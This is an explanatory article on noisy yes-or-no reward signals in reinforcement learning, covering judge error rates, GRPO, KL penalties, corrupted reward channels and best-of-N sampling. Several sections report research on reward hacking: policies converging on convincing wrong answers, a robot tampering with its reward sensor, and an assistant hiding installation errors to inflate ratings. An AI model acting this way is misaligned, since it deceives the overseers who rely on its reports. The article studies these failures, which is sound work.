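# Noisy binary reward signals in learning from expert demonstrations and preferences

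## What a noisy binary reward is

A noisy binary reward is a yes-or-no training signal that is correct only with some probability. Suppose a rater marks answers to mathematics questions as right or wrong, and is correct 80% of the time on both right and wrong answers. Given 100 answers, 60 of them right, the rater will on average approve 48 of the right answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. A learner trained on these marks receives 56 rewards, 8 of them for wrong answers, and gets no reward for 12 right answers. The 20 mistaken marks can't be identified from the marks alone. Some errors of this kind only slow learning, while others change what the learner ends up doing, and much of the research on noisy rewards is about distinguishing the two.

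The rater is one example of a judge, which can be a person, a program or a model. The true reward, which the designer wants the learner to maximise, is 1 if the outcome is good and 0 if it is not. The observed reward is the 0 or 1 that the judge gives. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call the average true reward the oracle reward and the average observed reward the verifier reward, and point out that a perfect judge is often too expensive or impossible to build. The designer also partly decides what counts as good. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer cares about valid reasoning, approving a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is an error.

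Accuracy, or p, is the probability that a judgement is correct, when that probability is the same for good and bad outcomes. The rater above has p = 0.8. Many judges are lopsided, however, and describing them takes two numbers. The false-positive rate a is the probability that the judge approves a bad outcome, and the false-negative rate b is the probability that it rejects a good one. For a judge with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 the possibilities are:

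| | Judge approves (observed reward 1) | Judge rejects (observed reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome (true reward 1) | 1 - b = 0.8 | b = 0.2 |
| Bad outcome (true reward 0) | a = 0.1 | 1 - a = 0.9 |

The gap between the two entries in the approval column, 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7, is Youden's J. In general J = 1 - a - b, and when both error rates equal 1 - p, J = 2p - 1, so the 80% rater has J = 0.6. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe a judge with J = 1 as perfect. At J = 0, the judge approves good and bad outcomes equally often and is no better than chance, and below 0, it approves bad outcomes more often than good ones. J is a safer summary than the share of correct judgements, because that share depends on the mix of good and bad outcomes. If only one answer in ten is good, a judge that rejects everything is right 90% of the time, but its J is 0.

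If errors depend only on whether the outcome is good, the average observed reward is a + J × (true reward). With the numbers in the table, this is 0.1 for a bad answer and 0.8 for a good one. A learner whose answers are good half the time averages 0.45, and one that never makes a mistake averages 0.8 rather than 1. The judge's accuracy therefore determines whether good or bad outcomes receive the higher average reward.

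### Where the judgements come from

The most direct source of a noisy binary reward is a person who watches a learner act and labels each action. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger in which the learner could receive the label "right" or "wrong" after a move. It assumed that the teacher knows the right move but that noise in the feedback channel sometimes corrupts the label, so each label is correct with a fixed probability. A hand-built table of correct moves replaced the teacher, so this probability could be set to 1, 0.8 or 0.55. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) used 26 volunteers as teachers, and its algorithm assumed an accuracy of 0.7 without measuring it. One advantage of labels is that the person doesn't need to be able to do the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human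 Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares this person to a sports coach, who can give an athlete useful feedback without being able to perform as well.

Demonstrations record what an expert did in each situation, but they don't explicitly label actions as right or wrong. They become a binary signal when each demonstrated action is treated as right. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives the learner a reward of 1 for matching the demonstrated action in a demonstrated situation and 0 for everything else. The zeros are noisy by design, because the learner's own actions enter the training data with a reward of 0 even when they resemble the expert's. These false negatives multiply as the learner improves. *SQIL* draws equal shares of demonstrations and new experience at each step, which stops the effective reward for imitation from sinking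 to zero. The ones can be wrong too, since not every demonstrator is an expert. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) models the data as a mixture of expert and non-expert behaviour, and assumes that the expert share is above one half. With language models, the reward can depend on the final answer alone. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts a model's attempts by whether they agree with the expert's answer, a test that can miss hidden mistakes and can penalise work that is partly correct.

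In a pairwise preference, the judge compares two outcomes and picks the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and fitted a reward function to their choices. The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing a clip with total reward R1 over one with total reward R2 is exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)). Under this model, people often err when the two rewards are close but almost never when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues thought people would still err at some constant rate when the difference is extreme, so they added a 10% chance that the person answers at random. A random answer is right half the time, so the error rate on the easiest pairs is about 5%. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated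 teachers, includes a simpler kind of error that reverses the preference with a fixed probability, the flip rate e. A comparison with e = 0.1 has an accuracy of 0.9.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats both preferences and demonstrations as noisy choices from a set of options. The options are two behaviours in a comparison and every possible behaviour in a demonstration. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) points out that if the demonstrator chooses perfectly, the demonstration implies a preference for the demonstrated behaviour over any alternative.

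Automatic checkers, or verifiers, score responses without a human judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing if it is not. In earlier practice, a second model trained to predict human preferences scored the answers. Gupta and Joshi group verifiers by what they do with a response. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a key. Execution-based checkers run the response, for instance by running a program against a set of tests or a formal proof through a proof checker. Model-based verifiers are language models that read and judge the response. All three kinds can make errors. For example, a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Measured error rates differ widely between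 verifiers.

### How a learner uses the reward

Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward to train a policy, which is the learner's rule for choosing actions or producing answers. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. The expected reward of a policy is the average reward of its answers, weighted by their probabilities. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, using the observed reward because only the judge's marks are available.

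Policy-gradient methods do this in small steps. The trainer samples answers from the current policy, and the judge scores them. The trainer then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers slightly more probable and low-scoring answers slightly less probable, and repeats the process. An answer the policy never produces never gets a score, so, as Rad and colleagues stress, the method can only strengthen what the policy already does at least occasionally.

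Repeated many times, these steps can move the policy far from where it started. Trainers commonly limit this movement with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting policy. This divergence is the average, over answers produced by the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy. The trainer maximises expected reward minus beta times the divergence, where the weight beta sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, used a beta of 0.04.

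The same paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has become the usual method for RLVR. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question (64 of them in the original work) and scores each answer against the rest of its group. If answer i has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i - mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. If rewards are yes-or-no and the judge approves k answers out of G, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G - k)) / G (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*).

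If a judge correctly scores a group of four answers, of which only the first two are right, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. If the judge wrongly rejects the second answer, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to √3/4, or about 0.43.

| Answer | True reward | Advantage with correct marks | Observed reward after one false negative | Advantage after one false negative |
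|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 | -0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | -1 | 0 | -0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | -1 | 0 | -0.58 |

The second answer loses its reward, and training now pushes it down by the same amount as the two wrong ones. The other answers' advantages also change, even though their rewards don't. Training pushes the first answer up more than before because it is now the only one rewarded, and pushes the wrong answers down less.

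If the judge had rejected all four answers, every reward would equal the mean and the group would produce no update. Bay and Yearick prove that, with yes-or-no rewards, the update from a question is the contrast between approved and rejected answers multiplied by the group's standard deviation. That multiplier is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. Noise can split a group that should be unanimous. Suppose the policy always answers some question correctly. A perfect judge approves all four answers, so there is no update. A judge with b = 0.2 that errs independently on each answer will split the group about 59% of the time (1 - 0.8⁴ - 0.2⁴), and each split favours some right answers over others. Over many groups, these updates cancel out if the rejections are random, but add up if the rejections always fall on the same kind of answer.

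### Random and systematic errors

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the outcome is good, and each judgement is independent of the others. The 80% rater makes random errors if the wrong marks are accidental slips. Every good answer then has the same 20% chance of being marked wrong, and an answer that fails on one reading may well pass on the next. A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the outcome, so it recurs whenever that property does. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a checker that compares strings of characters, which may reject "0.5" every time the key contains "1/2".

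Repeating the judgement can correct the rater's errors but not the string checker's. The majority verdict from three independent readings by the 80% rater is correct 89.6% of the time. When the string checker is wrong, running it again produces the same wrong verdict.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that a and b stay constant throughout training under random noise, but under systematic error they are averages over the policy's current outputs and change as the policy changes. If a model switches from decimals to fractions, the string checker's false-negative rate falls even though the checker hasn't changed. The false-positive rate can rise during training if a judge approves any answer that contains a certain keyword and the policy produces that keyword often enough for the reward to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi call such false positives exploitable. An error rate measured before training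 can therefore be a poor estimate of the rate at the end.

People's errors are not purely random either. Cederborg and colleagues treat a teacher's errors as independent, but concede in a footnote that someone who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again. The simulated teacher in their comparison made systematic errors because it knew only one winning strategy for Pac-Man and marked moves from a different winning strategy as bad.

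Papers use different letters for all these quantities. Griffith and colleagues write C for accuracy. Rad and colleagues write the rates a and b as δ_FP and δ_FN, while the survey by Gupta and Joshi uses ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. *B-Pref* writes the flip rate e as ε. The letters p and beta also have different meanings in different papers. Rad and colleagues use p for the probability of a bad answer, and Bay and Yearick use it for the policy's success rate; neither is the judge's accuracy. Beta is the weight of the KL penalty in *DeepSeekMath*, but in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* it measures how closely a person's choices follow the reward.

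## Theory: which outcomes earn the most expected reward

Training on observed rewards favours whichever outcomes the judge approves most often. If errors are purely random, a good outcome earns 1 - b on average and a bad one earns a, so the expected reward is again a + J × (true reward).

When both error rates equal 1 - p, a good outcome earns p on average and a bad one earns 1 - p. Good outcomes earn more whenever p is above 1/2, even by a small margin. At p = 0.51, for example, they earn 0.51 and bad ones earn 0.49. At p = 1/2 every outcome earns 0.5, so all policies do equally well. Below 1/2 bad outcomes earn more, and a learner with unlimited data would learn to produce them reliably. A designer who knew that p was 0.3 could reverse every mark and get the accuracy of a judge with p = 0.7, but it is impossible to tell from the marks alone whether p is above or below 1/2.

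In a single decision, the formula multiplies every expected reward by J and adds the constant a. If J is positive, this doesn't change the order of the expected rewards, so the best choice under the observed reward is also the best under the true reward. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) applies the same principle to policies that run indefinitely and compares them by average reward per step. A small J still shrinks the gap between good and bad choices, which slows learning. As Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO removes the constant anyway when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

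This argument needs a and b to be the same for every option. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) studies a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only a corrupted version of each reward, with separate error rates for each option. One motive was privacy, since users can randomise their feedback so that a recommender system never learns their real opinions. Suppose users like advertisement X 60% of the time, and its feedback has a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Its average observed reward is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52. Users like advertisement Y only 40% of the time, but if its feedback has a false-positive rate of a = 0.25 and b = 0, it averages 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55 and looks better than X. The paper assumes that the learner knows every option's error rates and can work back to the true averages, but designers seldom know a judge's error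 rates.

The simple threshold also depends on having only two reward levels. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) and similar work describe errors with a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true reward turns into each observed one. The 2024 paper notes that such errors can change which policy is optimal. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the judge records 0.5 correctly 80% of the time and as 1 otherwise, and records 1 correctly 55% of the time and as 0 otherwise. The judge is right more often than not at both levels, but the average recorded reward is 0.6 for the middle outcome and 0.55 for the best one.

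### When the constant matters

The constant is no longer harmless when the learner's choices affect how many rewards it collects. Over an episode of n steps, k of them good, the expected total reward is a × n + J × k. The first term grows with every step, good or bad.

Suppose a judge who is right with probability p = 0.8 approves or rejects each step, with approval worth 1 and rejection worth 0. Ten bad steps earn an expected 10 × 0.2 = 2.0, while two good steps that finish the task earn 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the learner earns more by taking the bad steps. In general, bad steps earn more if they outnumber the good ones by more than p / (1 - p) to 1, which is 4 to 1 here. If approval is worth +1 and rejection -1, each good step earns 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6 and each bad step earns -0.6. With the same judge, the ten bad steps now total -6 and the two good ones +1.2, so finishing the task earns more.

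Rewards of +1 and -1 can fail in the opposite direction if the judge is strict. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.6, J is a reasonable 0.35, but a good step earns 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2 on average. If a learner can end the episode immediately for a reward of 0, doing so earns more on average than taking any number of good steps.

Both problems have occurred in imitation learning. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for steps that the classifier attributes to the expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that one common reward formula is never negative, which encourages the learner to stay in the episode, while another is never positive, which encourages it to leave. The paper gives an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first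 state to the second and then to the goal, while a detour returns from the second state to the first once before finishing. The classifier gives the backward step a reward of about 0, the step from the first state to the second about 0.3, and the final step about 0.477. With future rewards discounted by 1% per step, the expert's route earns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, because the detour collects the 0.3 twice.

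*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. These biases can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues found that the always-negative reward could produce good results without any expert demonstrations on tasks where the goal is to finish quickly. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, tests for these biases with two tiny environments in which the learner can either continue or stop. Every step earns +1 in the first and -1 in the second, so a method biased toward stopping does badly in the first and well in the second. Kostrikov and colleagues addressed the biases by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of implicitly setting it to 0.

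Neither bias arises if every episode has the same length, or if the judge gives a single mark to a finished answer, as in RLVR.

In multi-step tasks, the judge can also mistakenly reward progress towards the goal as if it were the goal. Van Roy gives an example with three states: a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth -1, and a goal worth a large amount M. The learner must pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, and then faces a long wait in the common state. If the judge credits the intermediate state with just M/20 and the wait is long enough, staying in the intermediate state for ever earns the highest average observed reward, but its true average is -1 per step, the lowest possible. Van Roy sees the same pattern in Christiano and colleagues' experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the learner climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stalled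 at the top.

### Convincing bad outcomes

So far the judge has treated all bad outcomes alike. Real judges find some mistakes harder to spot than others. Suppose a model can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | True reward | Chance that the judge approves it | Starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 1 | 80% | 30% |
| B, plainly bad | 0 | 10% | 69% |
| C, bad but convincing | 0 | 90% | 1% |

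On the starting policy's answers, the judge is right 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 86% of the time. Its false-positive rate is about 11% and its J is 0.69, so an audit before training would find nothing alarming. Yet C has the highest expected observed reward, so the policy that maximises expected reward always gives C, and the judge is right on 10% of that policy's answers.

Without any penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the outcome that earns the most expected reward is a bad one if the judge approves some bad outcome more often than every good outcome the policy can produce. This condition doesn't depend on the judge's average accuracy. A judge who approves every good answer 55% of the time and every bad one 45% of the time is far less accurate than the one in the table, but every good answer still earns more expected reward than any bad one.

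False negatives do less harm in this respect. A learner that switches from decimals to fractions to satisfy the string checker still gives correct answers. The outcome with the highest expected reward remains a good one as long as the learner can reach at least one good outcome that is approved more often than every bad one. However, false positives on a single type of bad outcome can be enough to give that outcome the highest expected reward, and experiments with planted errors confirm that policies find such outcomes.

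### How the KL penalty changes the best choice

The KL penalty makes it costly to move from 1% to 100% on C. At the best policy under the penalty, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires the quantity

expected reward - beta × log(new probability / starting probability)

to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(expected reward / beta),

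where the probabilities are then scaled to sum to 1. For the three answers above, the result depends heavily on beta:

| Beta | A | B | C | Average observed reward | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.32 | 86% |
| 1 | 46% | 52% | 2% | 0.43 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 92% | under 1% | 8% | 0.81 | 74% |
| 0.04 | 71% | under 1% | 29% | 0.83 | 60% |
| 0.02 | 17% | under 1% | 83% | 0.88 | 22% |
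| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 10% |

The observed reward rises all the way down the table as beta falls, so someone watching only that reward would keep lowering beta. But the share of good answers peaks at about 92%, at a beta near 0.13, and then falls. A moderate penalty is weak enough to let the policy move away from B, which the judge scores as bad, but strong enough to limit the much larger relative move to C.

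A and C tie when the advantage of C in expected reward equals the cost of its rarity. C overtakes A if

(C's expected reward - A's expected reward) > beta × log(A's starting probability / C's starting probability).

Here the left side is 0.1 and the logarithm of 30 is about 3.4, so the tie is at a beta of about 0.029. If the starting policy had ten different convincing wrong answers at 1% each, with A still at 30%, the wrong answers together would match A at a beta of about 0.09. In general, bad answers make up more than half of the final policy's probability if their total starting probability, with each answer weighted by exp(expected reward / beta), exceeds the same weighted total for the good answers.

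With purely random errors, training multiplies the odds of a good answer by exp(J / beta), so for any beta the odds rise if J is positive and fall if J is negative. This fits the advice of Rad and colleagues that a KL penalty can prevent an extreme collapse but can't make a net-misleading judge useful.

### Corrupted reward channels

The three-answer example assumes that someone knows which answer is the convincing fake. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines when a cautious learner could work this out by itself, treating suspiciously high rewards as evidence of error. In the paper's model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower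 short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Such errors are systematic, since the reading is just as wrong on every visit.

Regret is the true reward a learner loses compared with a policy that knows the true rewards from the start. The first result is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no learner's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst learner. The proof pairs each world with its opposite. With yes-or-no rewards, for example, the judge is always right in one world, while in the other good and bad are swapped and the judge is always wrong. The judge gives the same marks in both worlds, so any learner behaves identically in both and loses in one whatever it gains in the other.

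That result allows for absurd worlds, so Everitt and colleagues added assumptions that should make the problem easier. Some states are safe, meaning that their observed rewards are always correct. The rest are risky, and at most q of them are corrupt. The learner can stay in any state and can reach any state from any other. High true rewards are also common. For any level d between 0 and 1, at most a fraction d of the risky states have a true reward below d, so at least half of them have a true reward of at least 0.5.

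Even so, they constructed a family of such worlds in which the average regret per step approaches 1 - 1/(number of risky states). With 100 risky states this is 0.99, nearly the maximum, and the construction needs only two corrupt states. After exploring, the learner settles in whichever state looks best. In one of the worlds that fit its observations, that state has the lowest true reward, and the state that looks worst has a true reward of 1. The result covers learners that maximise observed reward, and also Bayesian learners that treat observed rewards only as evidence and try to maximise the true reward. The Bayesian learner fails because nothing it can observe distinguishes the two worlds. (The proof for it needs a mild condition on its prior beliefs, which must lead it to prefer one state to all the others in at least one world.)

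This is a worst-case result about a specially constructed family of worlds. It shows that even if almost all of a judge's verdicts are correct, that doesn't guarantee that training will go well when the learner can seek out the incorrect ones. It doesn't predict how often real training goes wrong.

Everitt and colleagues found two ways around this problem. The first is to give the learner richer feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner gets information about a state's reward only while in that state, so it can't check a corrupt reading against other observations. It could if it also learned about the shower from the kitchen, for instance by asking a person there. Everitt and colleagues proved that the learner can recover the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority of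 the observations must be correct.

Demonstrations are of limited help because a supervisor's action mainly provides information about states reachable from the current one, and the learner may misread the action. In one example, the learner always perceives the supervisor as choosing to stay in a certain state. Either the supervisor likes that state or the state distorts the learner's perception, and both explanations fit all the data. A learner that considers distortion less likely stays in that state permanently.

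The second way is to optimise less hard. A quantilising learner picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of choosing the one with the highest. Under the same assumptions and with the best threshold, its average regret is at most 1 - (1 - √(q / number of states))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. The guarantee depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones above the threshold. In the three-answer example, a threshold of 0.75 would leave one good answer and one bad one, so the learner would be right half the time.

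Randomness alone doesn't keep a learner out of corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. A learner that only makes higher-reward actions more probable spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. The KL penalty has the same weakness. It restrains C in the example only because C starts out rare, and it doesn't protect against a convincing mistake that the starting policy already makes often.

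### Judges who see only part of what happened

Everitt and colleagues leave open where the corruption comes from, but one common source is that the judge doesn't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses people who compare two episodes from incomplete observations. The person forms a belief about what probably happened, estimates the total reward under that belief, and tends to prefer the episode with the higher estimate. The learner sees the full situation, and the training method wrongly assumes that the person does too.

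With unlimited comparisons, training then maximises what Lang and colleagues call the observation return, which is the total reward the person would estimate from what is visible. They proved that if a policy is optimal for this quantity but not for the true reward, it must differ from a truly optimal policy (one that doesn't also maximise the observation return) in at least one of two ways:

- In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the person overestimate its results by more than they would overestimate the optimal policy's, and looks better as a result.
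- In overjustification, the policy reduces the person's underestimation of its results, but at a cost in true reward.

In their first example, an assistant installs software and the person sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed installation can leave the log blank, just as if the assistant had never tried. Not trying is better than failing openly, and failing secretly is worst. The person's rating of a blank log is an average of the ratings for "didn't try" and "failed and hid it", weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. If the person thinks hiding is unlikely, a blank log gets a better rating than a visible error, and suppressing errors earns the most expected reward. In simulations, learners switched from hiding errors to installing openly at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

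In a second example, a successful installation produces no message by default, but the assistant can choose to produce a long, detailed log that the person would rather not read. The log earns more if the person suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the work. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, compares the two failures to his childhood chores. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, and carrying the broom through the living room while his parents were trying to watch television, so that they would see him working, is overjustification. Emmons also stresses that the definition of deception does not depend on what a system knows or intends. Trial and error is enough to produce the behaviour if it earns more approval.

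The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that the person's belief doesn't depend on which policy is being judged. If the person knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, they could work out its average true reward without seeing anything, and the discrepancy would vanish. Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge and reasoning unrealistic. They regard their model of how people choose as optimistic, because real people make further errors.

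They also asked whether a learner could correct the problem if it had a correct model of what the person sees and believes. It could in the detailed log example, where the comparisons contain enough information to recover the true reward, but not in the hidden errors example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons can establish how much the person would mind the suppression. In four simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour, a learner with the correct model chose the right one in three, and Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck.

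### Choosing among many samples

A judge's errors also limit what a designer can gain without any training, by sampling many answers and keeping one that the judge approves. For a judge that simply says yes or no, with a share g of sampled answers being good, the fraction of approved answers that are good is

(1 - b) × g / ((1 - b) × g + a × (1 - g)).

With g = 0.3, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this is 0.24 / 0.31, or 77%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that draws N answers, submits one of the approved ones at random, and fails if there are none. Its success rate is 24% with one sample, 65% with five and 76% with ten, and more samples cannot raise it above 77%. With few samples, the system fails mainly because it finds no approved answer, so false positives hardly matter, but with many samples they are what limits the success rate.

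The ceiling is much lower on hard questions. If only 1% of answers are good, 93% of the answers this judge approves are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) concludes that a pass obtained only after many failures is more likely to be a false positive. When human experts rechecked approved answers to mathematics problems, the proportion of false positives rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed.

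Many judges give a graded score instead, and the designer can raise the score an answer needs to pass. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed two methods of using these scores. Rejection sampling draws answers until one scores above a threshold, and best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Each threshold gives a false-positive rate and a true-positive rate (1 - b), and plotting one against the other across thresholds gives the judge's ROC curve. They proved that for any one question, the accuracy of both methods depends only on this curve and the share of good answers.

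With unlimited samples, both methods converge to the same accuracy, which depends on the start of the curve, where the threshold is so high that almost no answers pass. If a fraction g of answers are good, and a good answer is s times as likely as a bad one to get a top score, the limit is s × g / (s × g + 1 - g). With g = 0.3 and s = 10, the limit is 81%. It reaches 100% only if some good answers get scores that no bad answer gets.

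Drawing more samples can even make the final answer worse. Suppose a designer has the judge mark each of the three answers A, B and C many times and keeps the sample with the highest approval rate. The designer then keeps C whenever it turns up, and otherwise keeps A if it turns up. With N samples, the chance of ending with a good answer is 0.99^N - 0.69^N, which rises from 30% with one sample to 88% with ten, then falls to 37% with a hundred. Dorner and colleagues proved that best-of-N can decline like this only if the ROC curve isn't concave, which means that at some point raising the threshold removes good answers faster than bad ones. But *T1* (2025) proves that in a toy case with one right and one wrong answer, equally likely, if the checker beats chance on both, making it better at rejecting the wrong answer always makes best-of-N more accurate. This case has only one kind of wrong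 answer, so it can't include an exception like C, which the judge approves more often than the good answer.

A good ROC curve can't make up for a generator that rarely produces good answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the exact loss from resampling depends on both the curve and the generator's coverage of good answers.

Dorner and colleagues also connect resampling to training. If the judge's verdict on each answer is fixed, then as beta approaches 0, the best policy under the KL penalty becomes the starting policy restricted to approved answers. All approved answers earn exactly 1, whether right or wrong, so they keep their starting proportions. With the yes-or-no judge above, 77% of the policy's answers end up right. If a judge with the same a, b and J instead made its errors at random, with a fresh draw for each judgement, good answers would average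 0.8 and bad ones 0.1, and the best policy would approach 100% right.

Results from small trials don't determine the limiting accuracy. Low and high thresholds test opposite ends of the ROC curve, and Dorner and colleagues proved that the same early results are compatible with eventual accuracies of 0% and 100%. In their experiments, language models scored answers to school mathematics questions. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical for different judges up to three samples and then diverged. Across the full GSM8K test set of such questions, a 4-billion-parameter judge matched a 32-billion-parameter one with few samples, but a noticeable gap opened as the number of samples grew.

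## Theory and simulation: inferring the right action from labels and demonstrations

A learner can treat each judgement as evidence about which action is right and take the action most likely to be right, rather than maximising observed reward as if approvals were valuable in themselves. To do this, it needs an estimate of the judge's accuracy, because three approvals from a careful judge are stronger evidence than three from a careless one.

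Griffith and colleagues built an algorithm called Advise on this idea. Suppose a teacher with accuracy p has labelled an action "right" r times and "wrong" w times, and that the action was as likely to be right as wrong before any labels arrived. If the action is right, the probability of these labels is proportional to p^r × (1 - p)^w. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to (1 - p)^r × p^w. Dividing the first by the sum of the two and cancelling common factors leaves only the difference D = r - w:

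P(action is right) = p^D / (p^D + (1 - p)^D).

With D = 3, this probability is 98% for a teacher with p = 0.8 but only 65% for one with p = 0.55. For a given p, only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, so 13 "right" and 10 "wrong" labels give the same probability as 3 "right" labels alone.

Griffith and colleagues also assumed that each situation has a single best action, so a label on one action is also evidence about the others. An action's weight is then p raised to its own D, times (1 - p) raised to the sum of the other actions' Ds. Suppose Pac-Man can move in four directions, p is 0.8, "up" has D = 2, "left" has D = 1 and the other two have no labels. The weights are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1 : 1, so "up" is the best move with probability 73%. Each extra net "right" label multiplies an action's odds against any other action by p / (1 - p), which is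 4 here.

The learner in these experiments also received points from the game. It used them to estimate a second set of probabilities that each move was best. Advise then multiplied the two sets together and rescaled the results. Labels therefore have the most influence where the learner has little experience. The designer does not have to decide how many points a "right" label is worth.

### Tests in Pac-Man and Frogger

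Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that, unlike Advise, convert each "right" label into a bonus and each "wrong" label into an equal penalty. Reward shaping adds the bonus to the game's own reward, while action biasing adds it to a move's estimated value only when the learner is choosing. Control sharing sometimes overrides the learner's choice with the move that has the largest bonus. The test games were Pac-Man, on a 5 × 5 grid with one ghost, and Frogger, on a 4 × 4 grid with two cars. Winning either game earned 500 points and losing subtracted 500.

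The table shows how much each method gained over 300 games compared with the same learner without a teacher, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. Negative numbers mean the learner did worse with the teacher.

| Labels | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move, 100% correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
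| 10% of moves, 100% correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 50% of moves, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | -0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Every move, 55% correct | Pac-Man | -0.01 | -0.33 | -0.47 | -2.87 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | -0.32 |

Advise clearly lost in one case, Pac-Man with labels on half the moves and 80% of them correct. Griffith and colleagues attribute this partly to action biasing giving the learner an extra push towards the goal, which did no harm because labels were frequent enough. (Its small deficit in Frogger with 55% correct labels is well within the variation between runs.)

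Labels that were correct 55% of the time hurt the bonus methods most, whose settings Griffith and colleagues had tuned for perfect labels. In a follow-up, they varied the size of the bonus in action biasing. In Pac-Man, a bonus of 1,000 points helped when 80% of labels were correct. When 55% were correct, the same bonus made the learner do far worse than one without a teacher, and the best bonus was zero. The best bonus therefore depends on p, so a designer who doesn't estimate p still has to guess it indirectly when choosing the bonus.

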